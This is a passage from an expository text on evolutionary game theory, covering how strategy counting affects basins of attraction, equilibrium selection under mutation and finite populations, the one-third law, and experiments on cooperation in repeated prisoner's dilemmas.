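| Cooperative labels | Uncooperative labels | Cooperative basin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 11% |
| 2 | 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 2 | 26% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 1 | 98% |

Adding just one copy of each strategy lowers the cooperative basin's share of the volume from 33% to 26%. The extra labels make balanced mixtures of cooperators and defectors more common, and those mixtures are below the threshold for cooperation.

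Even a sensible modeller can in effect list the same strategy twice, because in repeated games, strategies that differ in principle often behave identically in practice. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.6, Tit-for-Tat needs half the population to take over from Always Defect. Another strategy, Grim, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. As long as nobody makes mistakes, Grim and Tit-for-Tat behave identically against each other and against Always Defect. Yet adding Grim to the model raises the cooperative basin from 50% to 75%.

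Golman and Page's finding that too many cooperative options shrink the cooperative basin needs similar care. Part of the effect comes from how the starting points are counted. With ten cooperative hunts, each starts with only one eleventh of the population on average, and hare hunting starts with no more than that. The result applies to a population that divides its efforts among ten options, not to one where nearly all cooperators have already chosen the same option.

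### When cooperation is new

If cooperation is a new idea, most populations start close to all-defect. A simple way to model this is to use the uncooperative labels above, with one Cooperate strategy, k copies of Defect, and all mixtures equally likely. This is equivalent to a two-strategy game in which the starting share of cooperators, x, has density k(1 − x)ᵏ⁻¹. The average starting share is 1/(k + 1), and the probability that it exceeds x* in a given population is (1 − x*)ᵏ. For example, an average starting share of 10% means k = 9.

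The table applies this formula to the stag hunt and to Tit-for-Tat against Always Defect with the payoffs used earlier.

| Average starting share of cooperators | Stag hunt, x* = 67% | Tit-for-Tat, δ = 0.9, x* = 6% | Tit-for-Tat, δ = 0.99, x* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (all shares equally likely) | 33% | 94% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 78% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.005% | 58% | 96% |
| 1% | practically 0 | 0.2% | 60% |

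In the middle column, the basin of cooperation covers 94% of the line, but cooperation wins only once in about 400 attempts if the average starting share of cooperators is 1%. The 6% that leads to defection lies next to all-defect, where a new behaviour has to begin.

Fair division has the same difficulty. Suppose a population has settled at the mixture of half modest and half greedy players, and some members of both groups begin to demand half. In the three-demand game, fair division takes over only if about 18% of the population make the change. So its 72% basin says little about whether a society with unequal customs would adopt fair ones. (Repeated small experiments might eventually carry a population over such a threshold, which is a question about noise rather than starting points.)

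The correct distribution of starting states depends on how the population came to be where it was, which a historian or an experimenter may know but a mathematical argument cannot show. Without such knowledge, an even distribution is a convention, and it tends to overstate the chance of reaching cooperation when cooperators are in fact rare at the start.

### Other ways to select an equilibrium

Game theorists have tried to identify the more plausible equilibrium without settling on a distribution of starting states. *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2015) compares three criteria for games between two groups with two strategies each. An equilibrium is basin dominant if it has the largest basin. It is centroid dominant if the population reaches it from the centroid, the point where both strategies are equally common in each group.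 It is risk dominant if the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger than at the other equilibrium.

Their two main results are:

- An equilibrium that is both risk-dominant and centroid dominant must have the largest basin.
- The equilibrium with the largest basin must be risk-dominant or centroid dominant.

In the single-population stag hunt, all three criteria agree, but they can disagree when the two groups have different stakes. Suppose that at mutual cooperation a buyer who deviates loses 40 and a seller 7, while at mutual defection a buyer who deviates loses 60 and a seller 3. The product of the losses is 280 for cooperation and 180 for defection, so cooperation is risk-dominant. But if half of each group cooperates at the start, buyers do better by defecting and sellers by cooperating. Buyers have more at stake, so they change faster under the replicator equation.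 By the time many sellers have begun to cooperate, most buyers have stopped, and the population ends in defection.

The conserved quantity from the earlier two-group game, adapted to these payoffs, gives a cooperative basin of about 47%. Defection is therefore centroid dominant and basin dominant but not risk dominant, which the second result allows. Multiplying all of one group's payoffs by ten makes that group learn ten times as fast, but it doesn't affect risk dominance because the two products being compared change equally.

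Centroid dominance replaces a distribution with a single starting point, but its result still depends on how strategies are counted. In the one-population stag hunt, the centroid is at 50% cooperators and leads to defection. Adding a copy of the cooperative strategy moves the centroid to two-thirds cooperators, exactly on the threshold. Adding a second copy moves it to 75%, which leads to cooperation.

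### Strategies that resist any combination of rivals

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many strategies, so any finite list of them is arbitrary. Dal Bó and Pujals (2020), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, therefore look for strategies that do well against every such list. They assume that in each round a player has a small chance of making the opposite of their intended move. A strategy has a uniformly large basin if the population returns to it whenever all other strategies together make up at most some fixed share K. The same K must work for every finite set of rivals, for all sufficiently patient players and for all sufficiently rare mistakes.

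Always Defect fails this test because its basins against Grim and Tit-for-Tat both shrink to nothing as players become more patient. Dal Bó and Pujals prove that every unforgiving strategy, meaning one that defects forever after some sequence of moves, also fails. Grim is unforgiving because a single mistake makes it defect forever.

Their proof constructs a rival that copies the unforgiving strategy except after that fatal sequence, when the rival cooperates once as a secret handshake. Two rivals then cooperate from there on, while a rival paired with the unforgiving strategy loses one round's payoff and then defects as well. After the sequence, the rival and the unforgiving strategy are therefore in the positions of Grim and Always Defect, so the unforgiving strategy's basin shrinks in the same way. With the usual payoffs, very rare mistakes and δ = 0.99, Grim's basin covers only about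 0.5% of the line between Grim and its forgiving rival.

They then consider symmetric strategies, whose next move depends on what happened but not on which player did it. When players are patient enough and mistakes rare enough, any such strategy with a uniformly large basin must earn close to R per round against itself, even after mistakes. So within this class, only cooperative and forgiving strategies can have uniformly large basins.

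Some strategies do pass, including win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If someone defects against it once, both players defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, so the cheater earns T + P over two rounds instead of 2R. Win-stay-lose-shift therefore needs 2R to be greater than T + P. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two are equal, so the condition just fails. Dal Bó and Pujals also show that a family of "trigger" strategies passes. These strategies defect for a limited number of rounds after a deviation and then resume cooperating.

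In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó and Pujals (2013) prove that a strategy can defeat each of two rivals from any mixed starting point and still lose when a tiny share of both is present. Testing a strategy against one rival at a time is therefore not enough. As a made-up example, suppose that strategy s earns 3 against itself and 1 against either rival. Each rival earns 2.99 against s, 1 against its own kind and 3 against the other rival. Alone, neither can gain on s. But if each has slightly more than 0.5% of the population, they benefit from each other enough to outgrow s, and s disappears. Because the replicator equation compares payoffs from pairs of strategies, Dal Bó and Pujals need to check only pairs of rivals, not larger groups.

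This approach removes the dependence on the list of strategies, but it does not produce a probability. K limits the total share of rivals, and with n strategies, the mixtures in which rivals have at most K make up Kⁿ⁻¹ of all mixtures. This fraction shrinks as the list grows. If K is a third, it is 11% with three strategies and 0.005% with ten. So a uniformly large basin protects a strategy that is already established, but it does not explain how a population would come to adopt it.

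Mistakes must also be rare even compared with players' impatience, 1 − δ. In the 2013 version, the permitted mistake rate for win-stay-lose-shift falls in proportion to (1 − δ)², so cutting impatience to a tenth requires mistakes to be a hundred times rarer. For asymmetric strategies, such as Tit-for-Tat, Dal Bó and Pujals have only a lower bound on earnings, which becomes weaker the more asymmetric the strategy is. They don't know whether an inefficient asymmetric strategy could pass. A forgiving rival differs from Grim only after a mistake, so when mistakes are very rare, the two earn almost the same and the rival would replace Grim very slowly.

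### What basin volume can still do

Basin volume is a genuine probability when researchers know the distribution of starting points and draw from it instead of drawing evenly.

When the basin covers everything except perhaps the boundaries, cooperation, or fairness, wins with probability one under any smooth distribution over the mixtures, so the distribution need not be known. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* has a result of this kind for a population of selfish people and people who dislike inequality. Pairs play a cake-division game repeatedly and learn as they go. Those who dislike inequality take over from any mixed start, under any rule by which more successful types grow faster, though this conclusion still depends on the model of learning.

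Volumes are also useful for comparing settings of the same model with the same list of strategies and one fixed distribution. In the repeated game, a higher δ lowers the threshold for Tit-for-Tat. Every starting share that leads to cooperation at the lower δ also leads to it at the higher one, so longer relationships raise the probability of cooperation or leave it unchanged under every distribution. The size of the increase depends on the distribution. When δ goes from 0.75 to 0.9, the probability of cooperation rises from 80% to 94% if all shares are equally likely, and from 13% to 58% if the average starting share is 10%.

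The same reasoning applies with more strategies whenever one basin contains the other. In the four-round game with unconditional cooperators, the cooperative basin has a volume of 53% under imitation and 27% under best response, and the larger basin contains the smaller. Imitation is therefore at least as good for cooperation wherever populations start.

When neither of two basins contains the other, populations may be more likely to start in the smaller one. Suppose people choose between hunting stags, whales and hares under best-response dynamics, and each cooperative hunt needs 40% of the population. Then 68% of starting points lead to cooperation. If the stag hunt instead needs only 20% and the whale hunt needs 60%, the cooperative basin grows to 76% of starting points. But a community that starts with 50% whale hunters, 15% stag hunters and 35% hare hunters, which would have cooperated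 under the old thresholds, now ends up hunting hares.

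## Noise, mutation and finite populations

Under the replicator equation, a population that reaches full cooperation or full defection stays there. Real people make mistakes and experiment, and if enough do so at once, they push the population into the other basin. In the early 1990s, several game theorists studied what happens when these mistakes and experiments never stop. The population then moves back and forth between its stable outcomes forever, and the share of time it spends in each does not depend on where it started. This approach requires assumptions about the mistakes and experiments rather than a distribution of starting points.

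### Counting the mistakes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added random mutations to a finite population in which the strategy that earns more spreads. Suppose 30 people play the stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds. In each period, everyone chooses the best response to the previous period's mixture, except that each person independently does the opposite with a small probability ε.

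If all 30 people cooperate and 10 make a mistake, the 20 remaining cooperators are exactly at the threshold. An eleventh mistake makes defection the best response, and in the next period everyone defects, apart from any new mistakes. If everyone defects, 21 people must cooperate by mistake in the same period before cooperation becomes the best response.

There are about 55 million ways to choose 11 people out of 30 and 14 million ways to choose 21. When ε is small, the chance of leaving cooperation in any period is therefore about 55 million × ε¹¹, and the chance of leaving defection is about 14 million × ε²¹. The average stay in each outcome is one divided by the chance of leaving it, so the ratio of time spent cooperating to time spent defecting is about 0.26 × ε¹⁰. As ε goes to zero, so does this ratio, and the share of time spent in universal defection approaches 100%. Universal defection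 is therefore stochastically stable, meaning that its share of time does not shrink to zero as mistakes become vanishingly rare.

In a population of N people, it takes about (1 − x*)N mistakes to leave cooperation and x*N to leave defection. Rare mistakes therefore select defection when x* is above one half and cooperation when it is below. In both cases, the selected equilibrium is risk-dominant and has the larger basin. But in this stag hunt, cooperation has a one-third chance based on basin volume and practically none under rare mistakes.

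### Three or more conventions

The economist Peyton Young reached the same conclusion for games with two strategies in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), using a model where players respond to an incomplete sample of past play. With more strategies, the stochastically stable outcome need not be risk-dominant, and finding it requires comparing all the routes between the equilibria.

*Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996) illustrates the method with norms about property in marriage. Each partner proposes that the man own everything, that the woman own everything, or that they own it jointly. If they agree on a sole owner, the owner gets 5 and the other partner gets 1. If they agree on joint ownership, each gets 3. If they disagree, they get nothing.

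When men own everything, a woman who accepts this gets 1 from each man who proposes it. If a share p of men propose joint ownership by mistake, she would get 3 from each of them, so she does better by proposing it too once 3p > 1 − p, or p > 1/4. If they mistakenly propose that the woman own everything, the threshold falls to 1/6, because she would get 5 from each of them. To displace joint ownership, 3/8 of one sex must concede everything by mistake.

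For each norm, Young adds up the mistakes needed to reach it from the other two norms by the easiest route, either directly or through one another. The total for joint ownership is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12, because one kind of sole ownership can flip to the other and then give way to joint ownership. The total for either kind of sole ownership is 1/6 + 3/8 = 13/24. Joint ownership has the lowest total, so it is stochastically stable. Norms that leave one side with little are easier to upset, because a few mistakes are enough to make that side want something else.

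### Radius and coradius

Comparing all the routes becomes laborious as the number of equilibria grows. Glenn Ellison (2000) introduced a test that is often simpler. The radius of an outcome is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin. The coradius is the smallest number of mistakes that is enough to reach that basin from any state. If an outcome's radius is larger than its coradius, it is the only stochastically stable outcome, and the expected time to reach it is at most of the order of 1/ε raised to the power of the coradius.

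In the stag hunt with 30 players, universal defection has a radius of 21 and a coradius of 11. For universal cooperation, the numbers are reversed.

Ellison also defined a modified coradius, which allows for stops along the way. Suppose it takes 3 mistakes to get from outcome A to an intermediate outcome M and another 2 to get from M to B, while getting back from M to A takes 3. Because M is stable, the population can wait there for the last 2 mistakes. The modified coradius therefore subtracts M's radius of 2, giving 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. At a mistake rate of 1%, the wait is then of the order of 100³, or a million periods, compared with 100⁵, or ten billion, if all 5 mistakes had to happen together.

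*Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (Levin and Loch-Temzelides, 2025) applies this idea to seed plants, which trade carbon for nutrients with fungi in their roots. An evolutionary tree of about 3,000 species suggests that plants have abandoned and resumed this partnership several times, usually passing through a partial form. In the paper's model, partnership is advantageous only if enough plants take part, but over a middle range of participation both strategies do equally well. Within that range, selection does not undo a mutation, so mutations can accumulate one at a time. If the range ran from 10 to 20 plants in a population of 30, going from no partnership to full partnership would take about 10 simultaneous mutations instead of 21.

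### How long the long run is

The figures for the 30 stag hunters show how slow the process can be when there are no intermediate stops:

| Mistake rate | Average stay in cooperation (periods) | Average stay in defection (periods) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,000 | 170 trillion |
| 5% | 9 million | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1% | 220 trillion | 8 × 10³⁴ |

If a period is a day and people make mistakes 1% of the time, a cooperating population of 30 lasts about 600 billion years on average before it collapses, which is more than forty times the age of the universe. In the long run it defects almost all of the time, but no real population will last long enough for that to matter. With 100 people, the average stay in cooperation rises to about 3 × 10⁴¹ periods.

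These waits are so long partly because the model assumes people make mistakes independently. A war or a famine that drove a third of the population to defect in the same week would end cooperation at once, and such events happen far more often than 11 unrelated mistakes coincide.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that historical factors largely determine behaviour in large populations where anyone can meet anyone. In such a population, the starting point and the basins of attraction matter over any period of practical interest.

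### Neighbours

Ellison also found that a population can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium much sooner if people interact only with a few neighbours. Suppose the 30 stag hunters stand in a circle, and each responds to what the two people next to them did in the previous period. Someone with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour sees 50% cooperation, which is below the threshold of two thirds, so they defect. If one person defects by mistake, both neighbours defect in the next period, while the person who made the mistake sees two cooperators and cooperates again. In the period after that, the first defector defects again, along with the people two places away on either side. Within 14 periods, every second person defects, and the two sets of people swap choices each period. If someone who is due to cooperate then defects by mistake, defection spreads through the other set in the same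 way, and all 30 end up defecting.

At a mistake rate of 1%, someone among the 30 makes a mistake about every four periods, so cooperation collapses in less than 30 periods on average. In a population with random meetings, it would have lasted 220 trillion periods. Cooperation cannot spread in the same way, because a cooperator at the edge of a cluster has one defecting neighbour and gives up.

The same mechanism helps cooperation when cooperation is risk-dominant. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75, Tit-for-Tat needs 20% of the population to take over from Always Defect. With random meetings, 7 of the 30 players must switch to it at once, which takes about 60 million periods at a mistake rate of 1%. In a circle, one neighbour playing Tit-for-Tat is enough to make a player switch to it, so cooperation spreads as defection did in the stag hunt and takes over in less than 30 periods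 on average.

In these examples, local interaction helps the population reach the equilibrium that rare mistakes select sooner, because a mistake needs to influence only the neighbours, not the whole population. It does not change which equilibrium the mistakes select.

### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Comparing 11 mistakes with 21 determines which outcome is favored only if people are equally likely to make mistakes in both. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that this assumption is hard to defend if mistakes represent experiments, because people who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment.

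In their example, two players earn 8 each if both play the first strategy and 6 each if both play the second. If they play different strategies, the one playing the first gets 0 and the other gets 4. The first strategy needs more than 60% of the population to spread, so equal mistake rates select the second. Now suppose the mistake rate is ε in the basin of the second strategy but εᵃ in the basin of the first, with a above 1. In a population of N, leaving the better equilibrium takes about 0.4N mistakes, which has a probability of order ε^(0.4aN). Leaving the worse one takes about 0.6N mistakes, with a probability of order ε^(0.6N). In a large population, the better equilibrium is therefore harder to leave if a is above 3/2.

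For our 30 stag hunters, the cutoff is 21/11, or about 1.9. If they make mistakes 1% of the time in the defection basin and 0.01% of the time in the cooperation basin, the population spends about 96% of its time cooperating.

Bergin and Lipman prove a general version of this result. For any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, or any mixture of such outcomes, some choice of small mistake rates for the different states brings the population's long-run behaviour as close to it as one likes. Mistakes therefore do not rule out any equilibrium without a further assumption, such as that they become rare at the same speed in every state.

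A fixed ratio between the mistake rates in the two basins is not enough to change which equilibrium wins as those rates approach zero. If people always make mistakes 100 times less often in the cooperation basin, defection still wins in this limit, because leaving defection takes ten more mistakes than leaving cooperation. Real mistake rates never reach zero, however, so the limit can mislead, as in the 96% result.

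Some kinds of variation do not change the original result. Under logit choice, a standard rule for noisy decisions, players are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff they would lose by it. How hard it is to leave an equilibrium then depends on the total payoff lost in the mistakes along the way. In the stag hunt, this total is about 5 for leaving cooperation and 20 for leaving defection, so defection remains the long-run outcome.

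Attitudes to risk can reverse it. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace a strategy's average payoff with

(1/β) ln(average of e^(β × payoff))

A positive β gives extra weight to good results and describes people who seek risk. A negative β gives extra weight to bad results. When β is zero, only the average matters. With this change, the threshold in the stag hunt becomes

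x* = (e^(βP) − e^(βS)) / [(e^(βR) − e^(βT)) + (e^(βP) − e^(βS))]

| β | Threshold x* | Outcome that rare mistakes select |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 96% | defection |
| 0 | 67% | defection |
| 0.28 | 50% | neither |
| 0.5 | 37% | cooperation |
| 1 | 16% | cooperation |

At β = 0.28, a person values an even chance of 4 or 0 at about 2.5, rather than at its average of 2. People who value it above 2.5 end up cooperating in the long run. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the same shift occurs in every two-strategy coordination game where one equilibrium pays more and the other protects players better against the worst case. If one equilibrium has both advantages, it remains stochastically stable whatever people's attitude to risk.

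### When two lucky cooperators are enough

The way people meet can also change the outcome. In the model of Mailath and colleagues, a strategy's success depends on its average payoff against the whole population. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996), each person instead plays one randomly chosen partner per period, and people then compare how well each strategy actually did.

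Suppose all 30 players defect, and two cooperate by mistake. If they meet each other, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, so cooperation looks better and everyone adopts it. At a mistake rate of 1%, such a meeting happens about once in 700 periods.

Luck can also favour defectors, but not as easily. If m defectors appear among cooperators and each meets a cooperator, the defectors earn 3 each. The m cooperators they meet earn nothing, so the 30 − m cooperators average 4(30 − 2m)/(30 − m), which is less than 3 only if m is at least 7. Leaving cooperation therefore takes seven mistakes and seven separate meetings with cooperators, which happens about once in 150 million periods. Robson and Vega-Redondo prove that rare mistakes select the payoff-dominant equilibrium in games of this kind, and that the population reaches it relatively fast.

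Their proof requires a large enough population. Miękisz points out in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that a single defector can upset cooperation in a very small one. With the stag hunt's payoffs, this happens among four players, where a lone defector earns 3 and the three cooperators average 2.7. The result can also fail in a very large population if only one person at a time reconsiders. Two lucky cooperators can then win over only one more person before the next round of meetings, and luck matters less because the results of all the meetings are close to the averages. Miękisz proves that, for a fixed mistake rate, almost everyone in such a population plays the risk-dominant strategy most of the time. If everyone reconsiders at once, the payoff-dominant equilibrium still wins in a very large population.

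I find these objections more damaging than the long waits. Arranging people in a circle can shorten the waits, but how people make mistakes and how they meet can change which equilibrium the population reaches, and we can't work out either from the payoffs alone.

### One cooperator in a population of defectors

In the models above, people nearly always choose the better strategy, and the outcome changes only if many of them make mistakes at once. Chance plays a larger part in biological evolution, where an animal with a slightly worse strategy may still leave more offspring than its rivals. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, asked how likely the descendants of a single cooperator are to take over a population of defectors.

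In their model, the population always has N members. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection. Without new mutations, one strategy eventually takes over. The probability that a newcomer's strategy takes over is its fixation probability, ρ. If payoffs had no effect on fitness, every member would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population, so ρ would be 1/N. Selection favours the newcomer if ρ is greater than 1/N.

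Let fᵢ be the fitness of a cooperator and gᵢ that of a defector when there are i cooperators. Then

ρ = 1 / [1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁g₂)/(f₁f₂) + … + (g₁…g_(N−1))/(f₁…f_(N−1))]

If selection is weak, each ratio gᵢ/fᵢ is about 1 − whᵢ, where hᵢ is the amount by which a cooperator's payoff exceeds a defector's. Each product is then about 1 minus w times the sum of the h values in it. Since hᵢ appears in N − i of the products,

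ρ ≈ 1 / [N − w × (sum of (N − i)hᵢ)]

This is more than 1/N when the sum is positive. The payoff advantage counts most when cooperators are few, because a lineage that begins with one member spends much of its time being small. In a large population, hᵢ is proportional to x − x*, and the sum has the same sign as

∫₀¹ (1 − x)(x − x*) dx = 1/6 − x*/2

The integral is positive when x* is below 1/3, a result known as the one-third law. Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak explain in *The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics* (2007) that selection favours a newcomer if its strategy would be the fitter one when a third of the population used it.

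### The law in numbers

With 30 players, ten rounds on average (δ = 0.9) and w = 0.01, a single Tit-for-Tat player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a 5.0% chance of taking over a population of defectors, compared with 3.3% for a neutral mutant. A single defector has a 0.9% chance of taking over a population of Tit-for-Tat players. If mutations are very rare and equally common in both directions, the population therefore spends 5.0/(5.0 + 0.9), or about 85%, of its time playing Tit-for-Tat.

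The one-third law holds for large populations. In smaller ones, a player who helps a partner also helps a competitor, so cooperation needs longer relationships. With the usual payoffs, the condition of Nowak and colleagues gives:

| Population size | Average number of rounds needed | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.68 |
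| Very large | 3 | 0.67 |

The law also requires weak selection, and the larger the population, the weaker selection must be. If w stays fixed while N grows, the first few cooperators are at a disadvantage over more and more steps. Nowak and colleagues show that the fixation probability then goes to zero, so a new cooperator has the best prospects in a population of intermediate size. *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Zhou and Qian, 2011) describes the threshold as a barrier between two valleys. The probability of crossing it falls exponentially with N, so doubling the population roughly squares that probability.

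When selection is weak, the barrier has little effect. In the stag hunt with 30 players and w = 0.01, selection works against a lone cooperator, but its fixation probability is still 2.9%, compared with 3.3% for a neutral mutant. If one birth in 10,000 is a mutation, cooperation replaces defection after about 12,000 generations on average. The best-responding population with a mistake rate of 1% would take 8 × 10³⁴ periods. Both models have the same payoffs and threshold, but in the first, the population can drift past the threshold one birth at a time.

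### Three thresholds for the same game

Both the one-third law and the risk-dominance condition depend on the payoff advantage hᵢ, but with different weights. If mutations are rare, the ratio of the two strategies' fixation probabilities determines where the population spends most of its time. Under weak selection, this ratio depends on the unweighted sum of the hᵢ. In a large population, that sum is positive when x* is below 1/2, the condition for risk dominance. The fixation probability of a single cooperator depends instead on a sum weighted toward small numbers of cooperators, which lowers the threshold for x* to 1/3.

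In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each condition corresponds to a value of δ:

| Condition | δ above | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| x* below 1 | 0.5 | If everyone already plays Tit-for-Tat, does a lone defector do worse? |
| x* below 1/2 | 0.6 | Does Tit-for-Tat have the larger basin, and does the population spend most of its time there if mistakes are rare and equally likely everywhere? |
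| x* below 1/3 | 0.67 | In a large population under weak selection, does a single Tit-for-Tat player have a better than neutral chance of taking over? |

When δ is between 0.6 and 0.67, selection works against a lone Tit-for-Tat player among defectors, but the population still spends most of its time cooperating because a lone defector among Tit-for-Tat players is even less likely to take over. Always Defect is evolutionarily stable at every δ by the standard definition. Nowak and colleagues proposed a stricter definition for finite populations, which also requires selection to oppose a newcomer's takeover of the whole population. In a large population under weak selection, Always Defect does not meet this definition when δ is above 0.67.

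## Experiments with people and microbes

Laboratory experiments can test whether cooperation spreads above the threshold and shrinks below it, because the experimenter chooses the payoffs and so knows where the threshold lies. Experimenters usually pair people at random many times and record how their choices change.

### The threshold as a belief

Experimental economists usually describe the threshold from a single player's point of view. Suppose you play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a stranger who will either defect in every round or cooperate for as long as you do. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if you think the chance that the stranger is a conditional cooperator is above x*, and defecting does if you think it is below x*. Economists call the beliefs between 0 and x* the basin of attraction of Always Defect, and the size of this basin is x*. If the basin is 16%, for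 example, cooperating is worthwhile even if you expect only one stranger in five to reciprocate.

The number is the same as in the population model, but interpreting it as a belief and as a boundary leads to different predictions. The belief applies before people know anything about each other, and a smaller basin should mean that more of them cooperate at the start. The boundary applies afterwards, as people learn from their partners.

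### Six repeated games

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested 266 students in 18 sessions of 12 to 20 people for *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. After each round, the computer ended the game with probability 1 − δ. When a game ended, each student started another with a new random partner, and each played between 23 and 77 games. The payoffs in points were always T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, while R and δ varied between sessions. The table shows how many students cooperated in the first round of a game.

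| δ | R | Basin of Always Defect | Cooperated in their first game | Cooperated, average of all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 100% | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

Cooperation is only weakly related to the size of the basin of attraction in the first game, but the two are almost perfectly correlated over the whole session. Experience seems to matter more than the beliefs people arrive with, which favours the population interpretation of the basin.

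Comparing the last two columns with the basin gives a rough test of the direction of change. Cooperation fell in the games where it started below the threshold, and rose in two of the three where it started above. In the third, with δ = 1/2 and R = 48, 57% cooperated at first, well above the threshold of 38%, but the average was only 39%.

To see whether longer sessions would have changed this, Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each student's choices and simulated sessions of 1,000 games. In the exceptional game, simulated cooperation stayed at around 40%. The two-strategy model does not explain this, because it predicts that a population will move away from the threshold.

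The students did not reliably cooperate in games where cooperation is an equilibrium. In the two of these games where Always Defect has the larger basin, first-round cooperation fell from 31% in the first ten rounds of a session to 22% after 110 rounds. In the three where cooperation has the larger basin, it rose from 47% to 71%, although three of the nine sessions ended with less cooperation than they began with.

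The basin calculation assumes that people play only Always Defect or a conditionally cooperative strategy such as Tit-for-Tat. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that Always Defect and Tit-for-Tat account for 80% of play late in the sessions. But in the game with δ = 3/4 and R = 40, they estimated that 30% of students cooperated unconditionally. As the four-round game showed, such players can greatly enlarge the basin of defection.

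The experimenters controlled the payoffs but not the share of students who cooperated in their first game. That share ranged only from 34% to 57%, so the experiment cannot show what happens when cooperation is new and almost everyone defects.

### Pooled data from 15 papers

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined their data with data from other laboratories, for a total of 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, including one-shot games, where δ is zero. This table also gives the share who cooperated in the first round.

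| Type of game | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Always Defect has the larger basin | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation has the larger basin | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Results vary widely around these averages, partly because S, the payoff for cooperating alone, affects the size of the basin of Always Defect but not whether cooperation is an equilibrium. In one game with δ = 0.75, the loss from cooperating alone was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation. Cooperation was an equilibrium, but the basin of Always Defect was 80%, and at most 5% of people cooperated in the seventh game.

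Risk dominance also leaves much unexplained. In two treatments with δ = 0.875, the basin of attraction of Always Defect was 5% in one and 35% in the other, so cooperation was risk-dominant in both. In the seventh game, 86% of subjects cooperated in the first treatment but only about a third did in the second.

Among games where cooperation was risk-dominant, a basin of Always Defect that was ten percentage points smaller went with about 11 percentage points more cooperation by the fifteenth game. Where Always Defect had the larger basin, cooperation was low and the size of that basin made no reliable difference.

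This slope is gentler than the replicator equation implies, since that equation sends every population to one extreme or the other. The share who cooperate also differs from 1 − x*, which is what we would see if people's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) refitted the pooled data for the sixteenth to twentieth games and estimated first-round cooperation at 84%, 50% and 24% for defection basins of 4%, 33% and 69%. Evenly spread beliefs would give 96%, 67% and 31%, so reading the volume of the cooperative basin as the probability that someone cooperates would overstate cooperation in all three cases.

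Chance also affects what people learn. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous partner had begun by cooperating, and about 6 points more likely if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that, when beliefs are close to the threshold, such accidents could lead similar groups to very different outcomes.

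The survey cannot show that basin size is the best possible predictor, because in its data basin size has a correlation of −0.92 with another measure, the gap between δ and the lowest δ at which cooperation is risk-dominant. Finding out which predicts better would take experiments with payoffs chosen to separate the two measures.

### Games with a known last round

If both players know when a repeated prisoner's dilemma will end, mutual defection throughout is the only equilibrium outcome. Each player does better by defecting in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But people do cooperate in such games, and they cooperate more when the games are longer. A common explanation is that they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds.

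Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a different explanation, that people may cooperate more in longer games because the threshold between Always Defect and a conditional cooperator is lower. The formula for a fixed number of rounds gives this lower threshold even though conditional cooperation is not an equilibrium strategy when the last round is known.

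The experiment used two sets of payoffs, one easier for cooperators than the other, in games of four and eight rounds. The design gave the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game the same basin of Always Defect, about 41%. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in both and did not differ significantly over up to 30 games, although people should have cooperated more in the longer game if the number of reasoning steps mattered by itself. First-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% in the easy eight-round game, where the basin was 19%, and fell to about 20% in the difficult four-round game.

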